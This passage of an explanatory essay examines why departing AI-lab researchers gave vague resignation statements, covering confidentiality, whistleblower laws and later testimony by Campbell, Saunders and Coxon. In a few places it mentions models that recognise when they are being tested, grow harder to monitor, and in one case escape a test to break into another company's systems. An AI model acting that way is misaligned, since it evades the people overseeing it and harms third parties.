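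Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A rival could copy a training method, and a terrorist could learn from the results of a test on biological weapons. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, former OpenAI researcher William Saunders defines trade secrets as information that would help another organisation replicate a system and remove the company's advantage. He defines confidential information as anything non-public, including internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage. Judging by their titles, most of Sharma's documents seem to be confidential but not trade secrets. Anthropic could find out how much of the vagueness in his statement was due to secrecy by letting him publish them with any trade secrets removed.

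Confidentiality explains only part of this vagueness. Sharma could have written that the pressure came from launch dates or customers without revealing much. A strict reading of Saunders's wider category would forbid even that, but Leike said publicly that his team was struggling for compute, which was also internal information. Researchers evidently differ in how strictly they read their agreements or in how much risk they will accept.

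The people who described the Superalignment team's refused requests to the journalist Jeremy Kahn did so in detail but anonymously, even identifying the executive who delivered the refusals. So at least some insiders had specific complaints in 2024 but would not make them under their own names. They were bound to secrecy, but they also feared for their jobs and shares.

### Friends, careers and shares

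Part of the vagueness comes from outsiders reading messages written for colleagues who already knew the details. Sharma addressed his letter to "Dear Colleagues", praised their kindness and, by his own account, wanted to say goodbye "lovingly". He had not expected so many other people to read it. A colleague who wanted to know what he meant by pressure could presumably have opened the two documents or asked him. Campbell also wrote her farewell for colleagues before publishing it.

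Affection for colleagues probably explains why the statements contain so few names. Kalinowski expressed respect for Altman while objecting to his company's contract, and Robinson called the culture broken but described the people in it as smart and hard-working. Affection is a less convincing explanation for why the statements leave out specific decisions, because a researcher can criticise a rushed launch without saying who rushed it.

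A financial motive for vagueness is easier to test. Former employees often still own shares in the company they left, and a damaging revelation could make those shares worth less. If that were the main reason for vagueness, the people who had given up the most money should have been the most specific. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million and Jacob Coxon left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, yet neither gave an example of wrongdoing when he announced his departure. Both cases count against the theory, though Coxon's is weaker evidence because he kept his OpenAI shares.

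Fear for one's career is harder to rule out. There are only a few frontier labs, and if a researcher publishes one employer's secrets, the others may not hire them. Staff also notice what happens to people who object from inside. In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed its planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the firing was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. Sayidali and colleagues do not claim to know who is right, but they argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that the people still working there can see this.

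Landymore offers a less flattering explanation, that some resignations are "self-exonerating advertisements" for the person leaving or for their next company. A few dark hints can attract more attention than a dull account of a missed test, and nobody can refute them. But Landymore concedes that his explanation hardly fits Sharma, who planned to study poetry. Sharma also responded to invitations from podcasts and news programmes by announcing a period of silence, although he used the attention to restart his newsletter.

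### Worries about things that have not happened

Some researchers may have had nothing more specific to tell. Coxon told Axios that "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", which is a claim about what pressure does to a company and needs no example from Anthropic. The most concrete things he described were "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing ahead, and models that know when somebody is testing them. Neither is a scandal, but both would matter a good deal if models became much more powerful.

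This explanation fits Coxon better than any other, and it also fits Miles Brundage's view that no lab was ready for AGI. Researchers who expect harm from more capable future systems cannot name anyone those systems have already hurt.

There may also have been no single decision that made them leave. Leike described a change "over the past years", Ngo wrote that his choice had no single main driver, and Sharma wrote that he found himself "continuously" reckoning with the situation. When doubts build up slowly, the last incident before someone resigns can be trivial, and an honest writer might leave it out because mentioning it would mislead readers.

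But Sharma and Leike were also writing about the past. Sharma said he had "repeatedly seen" how hard it was to act on values, so he must have had occasions in mind, and Leike wrote that his team had struggled. A prediction can also be precise. Hitzig named the rules she expected OpenAI to loosen, so readers could check her forecast against what the company did. Coxon could have named the steps in Anthropic's oversight that he expected it to skip first.

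### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signers wrote that their confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising the risks with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name.

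They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

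OpenAI's reversal had already met most of the first request for its own former staff, and the company set up an anonymous hotline, which partly meets the second. Only the fourth would have helped someone in Sharma's position publish his documents. It is also the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed. But the signers accepted that once a proper anonymous process existed, people should try it first.

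Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signers had "surprisingly little to say" about what safe development would look like. Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, had made one specific complaint to *The New York Times*, that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, but later admitted to the unapproved test in India. The one claim that outsiders could check therefore had some basis. That does not prove the vaguer charges, but it is a reason not to assume that a vague public complaint has no facts behind it.

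### What whistleblower law protects

The signers also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were legal. Sayidali and colleagues agree. A federal law protects warnings about a "substantial and specific danger", but only by government employees. Federal law protects private-company employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states, though not New York, protect only reports of broken laws.

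In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and other investments. They alleged that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators, partly by making them waive their right to whistleblower rewards. The SEC forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it. This rule gives researchers a safe way to report that a company has misled its investors, for example, but not that a model is dangerous. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so its silence does not show whether the complaint had merit.

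California's AI safety law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It protects employees who warn the authorities, or a manager with the power to act, about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law itself. The threshold for a catastrophe is high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed whom the law protects. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, which would probably have included Sharma but not Coxon, who trained models.

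The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced by Republican senator Chuck Grassley in May 2025, would go further by protecting AI company employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. Employees would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was real, and companies could not use contracts signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026, Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Their amendment would also cover contractors.

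| Measure | Position in late 2026 | Whom a researcher could tell | What they could disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn principles | A voluntary request to companies | The board, regulators or an independent body, and the public if those channels fail | Concerns about risk, including some confidential information |
| SEC rules | In force | The SEC | Possible breaches of securities law |
| California's SB 53 | In force | State or federal authorities, or a manager with power to act | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53, if the researcher's job covers such risks |
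| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed; not law at the start of December | Government bodies, or people inside the company | Substantial and specific dangers, and breaches of the law |

Sayidali and colleagues use the attack on Hugging Face to show why the wording matters. Suppose an OpenAI employee had seen beforehand that the model might escape its test and break into another company's systems. The federal bill could protect the employee's warning to the government, but SB 53 might not, because one break-in would probably not kill 50 people or cost $1 billion.

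Even if these laws worked as intended, they would do little to make resignation letters more specific. They protect people who take details to an official, and a researcher who posted the same details on X could still be breaking a contract. Sharma might also have struggled to use such a law, since the "pressures to set aside what matters most" in his letter are not a specific danger unless his documents describe one.

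Vague statements have still had some influence on Congress. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) cites a report that the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on an AI safety bill, largely because of Coxon's resignation. But *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills that month.

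Three broader bills were before Congress or in draft by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of them would override stronger state laws, and considers the draft SAFE AI Act the toughest. Under that act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Officials could then see a bad test result without relying on hints from employees who resign. Most of the act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

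## What changed when they testified or were questioned

Three people whose exit statements gave little detail later answered questions about what they had seen. Rosie Campbell left OpenAI in late 2024 and testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company in May 2026. William Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024 and testified to a US Senate subcommittee that September. Jacob Coxon spoke to Axios the day after he announced he was leaving Anthropic. The table compares their later accounts with their exit statements on incidents, people, checkable facts, and claims they narrowed or withdrew.

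| | Rosie Campbell | William Saunders | Jacob Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit statement | Message to colleagues, late 2024 | Short online notice, spring 2024 | Posts on X, 8 September 2026 |
| Later account | Court testimony, 7 May 2026 | Senate testimony, 17 September 2024 | Interview with Axios, 9 September 2026 |
| Incidents named | Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India, already public | None with a date | The summer's break-outs, already public |
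| People blamed | None, though she had doubts about the new directors as a group | None | None |
| Checkable facts added | About half her team left rather than take other jobs at OpenAI | Hundreds of staff could have stolen GPT-4 | How long he was at Anthropic, and what shares he gave up |
| Claims narrowed or withdrawn | AGI probably needs large funding; OpenAI is safer than xAI | None, because his notice had made no complaint | He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety |

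None of the three accused a particular person of anything, unlike the former executives and directors who testified about Altman.

### Campbell's farewell and her testimony

Campbell's farewell was mostly affectionate. She was glad that OpenAI had supported her "slightly weird kind of policy research", but she had been "unsettled by some of the shifts" of the previous year and by the loss of people who had shaped the company's culture. She told her colleagues, among other advice, that the mission was not simply to build AGI and that they were making more than "just another tech product". Her colleagues could probably tell what she was criticising, but an outsider would have had to guess.

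Musk's lawyers called her as a witness about 18 months later. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she told the jury that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined in 2021 and that people often talked about AGI and safety, but that over time it became "more like a product-focused organization". Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that she believed the company was abandoning its commitment to safety. That is much blunter than her farewell, but her advice about tech products suggests she already held some version of this view in 2024.

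Campbell testified that about half her team left OpenAI rather than take other jobs there. Miles Brundage had told colleagues that the team's members would move to other parts of the company, so her testimony is useful evidence of what happened to the work after OpenAI broke up the team. She also said that the directors who joined after Altman's return in November 2023 lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced, Piedmont Exedra reported.

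She also told the jury that, like Sutskever, she had signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return to save the company. She feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its employees would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. This testimony did not help Musk, who wanted the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board, and her reason for signing gave Altman little help.

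The only incident she named was Microsoft's use of GPT-4 in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. It had been public for nearly two years, and her testimony added little to what newspapers had already reported. She agreed that the model posed no great risk, but said OpenAI had to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

### What she conceded under cross-examination

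Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that building AGI probably required a lot of money. According to TechCrunch, she added that creating a superintelligent model without the right safety measures would not fit the mission of the organisation she had joined. Piedmont Exedra reported that she said compute was needed for commercial products but "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

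The two seemingly contradictory accounts are consistent if Campbell was distinguishing between building AGI and making sure that it benefits humanity, as she had in her farewell. She would then have conceded that AGI is expensive, but not that OpenAI had to become a product company to do its job.

Her concession still weakens the simplest form of her complaint. The research-focused OpenAI she remembered from 2021 could not have paid for the later models, so its managers had to find more money. But they might have done that and kept her team, which was surely a tiny part of the budget.

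The lawyers also had her admit that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. She called this her "speculative opinion", and she had worked at only one of the two companies. Her answer could embarrass Musk, but it was weak evidence about whether OpenAI was careful enough, because a company can be safer than one rival and still break its own rules.

### Dates that the trial coverage confused

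Most people know Campbell's testimony only through news articles, and these contain some mistakes. Piedmont Exedra reported that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was going to dissolve both the AGI Readiness team and the Superalignment team. OpenAI had already dissolved Superalignment in May, when Fortune reported that both its leaders had resigned, and Saunders told senators in September that the team no longer existed. OpenAI disbanded AGI Readiness in October.

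Either Campbell or the reporter mixed up the dates. OpenAI closed the two teams five months apart, each around the time that team's leaders resigned. Closing both within a few weeks would have looked like a single decision to give up long-term safety work, but the longer gap leaves more room for separate explanations.

TechCrunch wrote that Campbell joined the AGI Readiness team in 2021. She said she joined OpenAI that year to help set up safety rules for outside developers using its models, and later moved to policy research. Business Insider conflated two disputes about the safety board, describing GPT-4 Turbo as the model launched in India. Microsoft's test there used an early version of GPT-4, about a year before GPT-4 Turbo came out.

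### Saunders, from silence to the Senate

Saunders spent three years on OpenAI's alignment team, which became Superalignment, and managed four people who tried to work out what happens inside language models. Months after he resigned, he announced his departure in a short notice posted under the name William_S. It listed his projects and ended with his resignation date, 15 February 2024. When a reader asked why he was posting it, he replied, "No comment." Other readers guessed that he had signed a contract he was forbidden to mention. Gizmodo's *William Saunders* said it was "unclear why exactly he resigned".

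On 23 May OpenAI released most former staff from their promises not to criticise it. Saunders signed the Right to Warn letter on 4 June and discussed his reasons on a podcast three days later, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety* (2024). The timing does not prove he had signed such a promise, but of those who left, he best fits the explanation that legal agreements kept people silent.

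He was more vivid in another podcast, which *Former OpenAI employee*, an Inquirer article, dates to 3 July. Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* quotes him as saying, "I really didn't want to end up working for the Titanic of AI." He said he used to ask himself whether OpenAI was more like the Titanic or the Apollo space programme. He thought the company was on course to change the world, but that when it released something its priorities were "more like a product company", as quoted by Windows Central.

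Saunders's Titanic comparison made headlines, but nobody can check it. The Inquirer article also turned it into a charge that Altman was building the Titanic of AI, although Saunders does not mention Altman in the words quoted.

Saunders gave the Senate a much more useful statement on 17 September. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He added that OpenAI publicly claimed to take security seriously but had not made it a priority.

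This was the most specific accusation in the three later accounts. Saunders made it under oath and partly from his own experience, since he said he could have taken the models himself. He was probably less sure about the hundreds of others. He wrote "engineers", but Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) of the hearing records him saying "employees", which covers more people.

He gave no dates, did not describe the weaknesses and did not allege any theft. Leaving out the technical details was reasonable, because a thief could use them if OpenAI had not fixed the problem. Dates would have been safer to give. OpenAI could test the claim by having an outside auditor examine its old access records and publish how many people could have copied GPT-4, and for how long.

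Other parts of his testimony were closer to an ordinary exit statement. He said OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" in its testing, but gave no example. He also warned that its new model, o1, could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had announced o1 only days earlier, seven months after he left, so he presumably learned this from what the company had published.

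Saunders still gave his reason for resigning in one sentence: "I lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI." Daniel Kokotajlo had written almost the same thing months earlier. By September, though, Saunders also blamed the whole industry, because he thought every company had incentives to put rapid development first.

### Coxon's interviews

Coxon's post almost immediately drew complaints that it lacked evidence. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted screenshots, emails or an example of managers ignoring a warning. She quoted Puck News journalist Ian Krietzberg, who said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic" because he had revealed nothing new about their practices. Forlini thought more detail might already have led to changes, but she also suggested that a vague post could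 make it easier for other researchers to speak, since they would not feel they had to prove everything.

Coxon narrowed his claim when questioned. He had written in the post that "Neither company is acting responsibly," as Nolan reported, which a reader could easily have taken to mean that Anthropic was skipping safety tests. The next day he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners later, or "skip steps in the oversight process".

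The post objected to the race itself, so he did not contradict himself, but people could no longer reasonably cite it as evidence of misconduct at Anthropic.

His answer is also rather weak evidence in Anthropic's favour, because he had been there for four months, working on pretraining, and the people who would notice a skipped safety test mostly work elsewhere in the company. His answer did not cover OpenAI.

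The interview also clarified which of his worries made him resign, something his post had not explained. Axios describes his breaking point as the combination of pressure to win and models that were becoming harder to monitor.

Television interviews seem to have added more drama than detail. Coxon had told Axios that "the word doom is kind of silly", but in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough"* (2026), he said that AI development "doesn't look that different from" the film *Terminator*. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) introduced him as a former safety researcher, a job he never had. The error matters because viewers would expect a safety researcher to know whether Anthropic's tests were adequate.

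### Why later accounts contain more detail

A court can order people to testify, and a private confidentiality agreement does not usually excuse them from answering. American law also generally protects witnesses from defamation suits over what they say in court. These protections don't cover someone who posts the same facts on X.

Testifying to Congress does not always free people to speak to the same extent. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, testified beside Saunders and told the senators she would answer as far as she could "without breaching any confidentiality obligations". When one of them asked for examples of weak safeguards at OpenAI, she cited the India test and the hurried launch of GPT-4o, and noted that the press had already reported such incidents, which allowed her to be specific.

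Questions also bring out facts that people would leave out of a farewell. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, read Toner a passage in which Altman had told the same subcommittee that OpenAI tests every new system extensively before release, and asked her whether it was accurate. "I believe it is possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way," she answered, in Hendrix's transcript. She thought the real question was how much testing was enough, and whether safety staff joined a project at the start or a couple of weeks before launch. Hawley was plainly sympathetic to her, but she still made a concession in reply that OpenAI could have quoted.

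Campbell and Coxon made their main concessions in the same way. Campbell had no reason to mention xAI in her goodbye to colleagues, and Coxon's post would have been less striking if he had said he saw no wrongdoing at Anthropic.

People also become more specific when a company gives them something specific to respond to. Steven Adler's exit thread was about the race to AGI in general, while his later essay responded to a claim by Altman about mental health.

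### Why the added detail can mislead

Later events affect how people remember earlier ones. Saunders testified that Superalignment's leaders resigned after struggling to get resources, but he had left in February 2024, three months before they did. He knew what the team had been through until then, and must have learned the rest from former colleagues or the news. By the time Campbell testified, critics had been calling OpenAI a product company for two years. Her phrase is close to the one Saunders used in July 2024. They may have seen the same change independently, or she may have picked up a common way of describing it.

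Exit statements are useful here because the researchers wrote them before most of this happened. Campbell's farewell already contained the beginnings of her later complaint, which makes the complaint more credible. Saunders's notice contains no opinions, so it cannot show whether he was already worried about security when he left.

Lawyers decide which former employees a jury hears, and Musk's side wanted people who thought OpenAI had strayed from its mission. The number of critics who testified therefore doesn't show how common that opinion was among former staff. OpenAI's lawyers were just as selective in their questions. They asked Campbell to compare OpenAI with xAI, which helped their client, rather than with Anthropic, which might not have.

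Some witnesses have also become campaigners by the time they testify. In his statement, Saunders asked for independent testing, protection for whistleblowers and a new oversight body. In October 2026 Julie Menin, the Speaker of the New York City Council, asked Coxon to appear at a hearing on a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Campaigners have a reason to choose their most alarming examples and leave out the reassuring ones. The examples may still be true, and Saunders presumably wanted better laws because of what he had seen. But if everyone at a hearing wants new rules, they are less likely to notice that a danger was exaggerated.

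Representatives of some of the largest AI companies were due to testify at the New York hearing, as well as critics. At the 2024 Senate hearing, by contrast, all four witnesses wanted stronger regulation, and nobody from OpenAI was on the panel to dispute what Saunders said about its security.

### How the trial ended

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of evidence and less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims the same day, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

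Musk had claimed that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman betrayed a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by doing so. He had three years to sue. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* explains that OpenAI argued this deadline ruled out claims over any harm before August 2021. Its lawyers said Musk had waited too long, because his donations stopped in 2017 and OpenAI set up its for-profit company in 2019. The judge had twice left that question to the jury, Schrager reported in the Daily Journal.

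The time limit had little to do with what Campbell described. She joined OpenAI in 2021, the India test took place in 2022, and the company closed the two safety teams in 2024. The jurors were deciding when Musk should have sued over the company's turn towards profit, so they did not need to decide whether she was right about safety or whether they believed her.

They never ruled on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also did not rule on the claim that Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, or on OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival company.

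A verdict for Musk would not have settled much about safety either. Fortune (2026) quoted the judge as saying early on, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," and she told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity. Musk's only expert witness on the technology, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified that pursuing AGI was in tension with keeping it safe. But after OpenAI objected, the judge stopped him from discussing his larger fears about human survival, according to *Elon Musk’s only expert witness at the OpenAI trial*.

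To win, Musk had to connect such worries to a specific promise that OpenAI had broken. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) pointed out that a warning about the whole industry's incentives could not do that. Campbell came closer, because the India test involved a specific rule. But Microsoft had run the test, and one missed approval is far from proof that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity.

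OpenAI won because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict neither clears the company's safety record nor counts as a finding against it. Critics can still cite the testimony, which was given under oath. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that he would struggle, because the time limit was a question of fact and she saw so much evidence for the jury's finding that she was "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, 2026).
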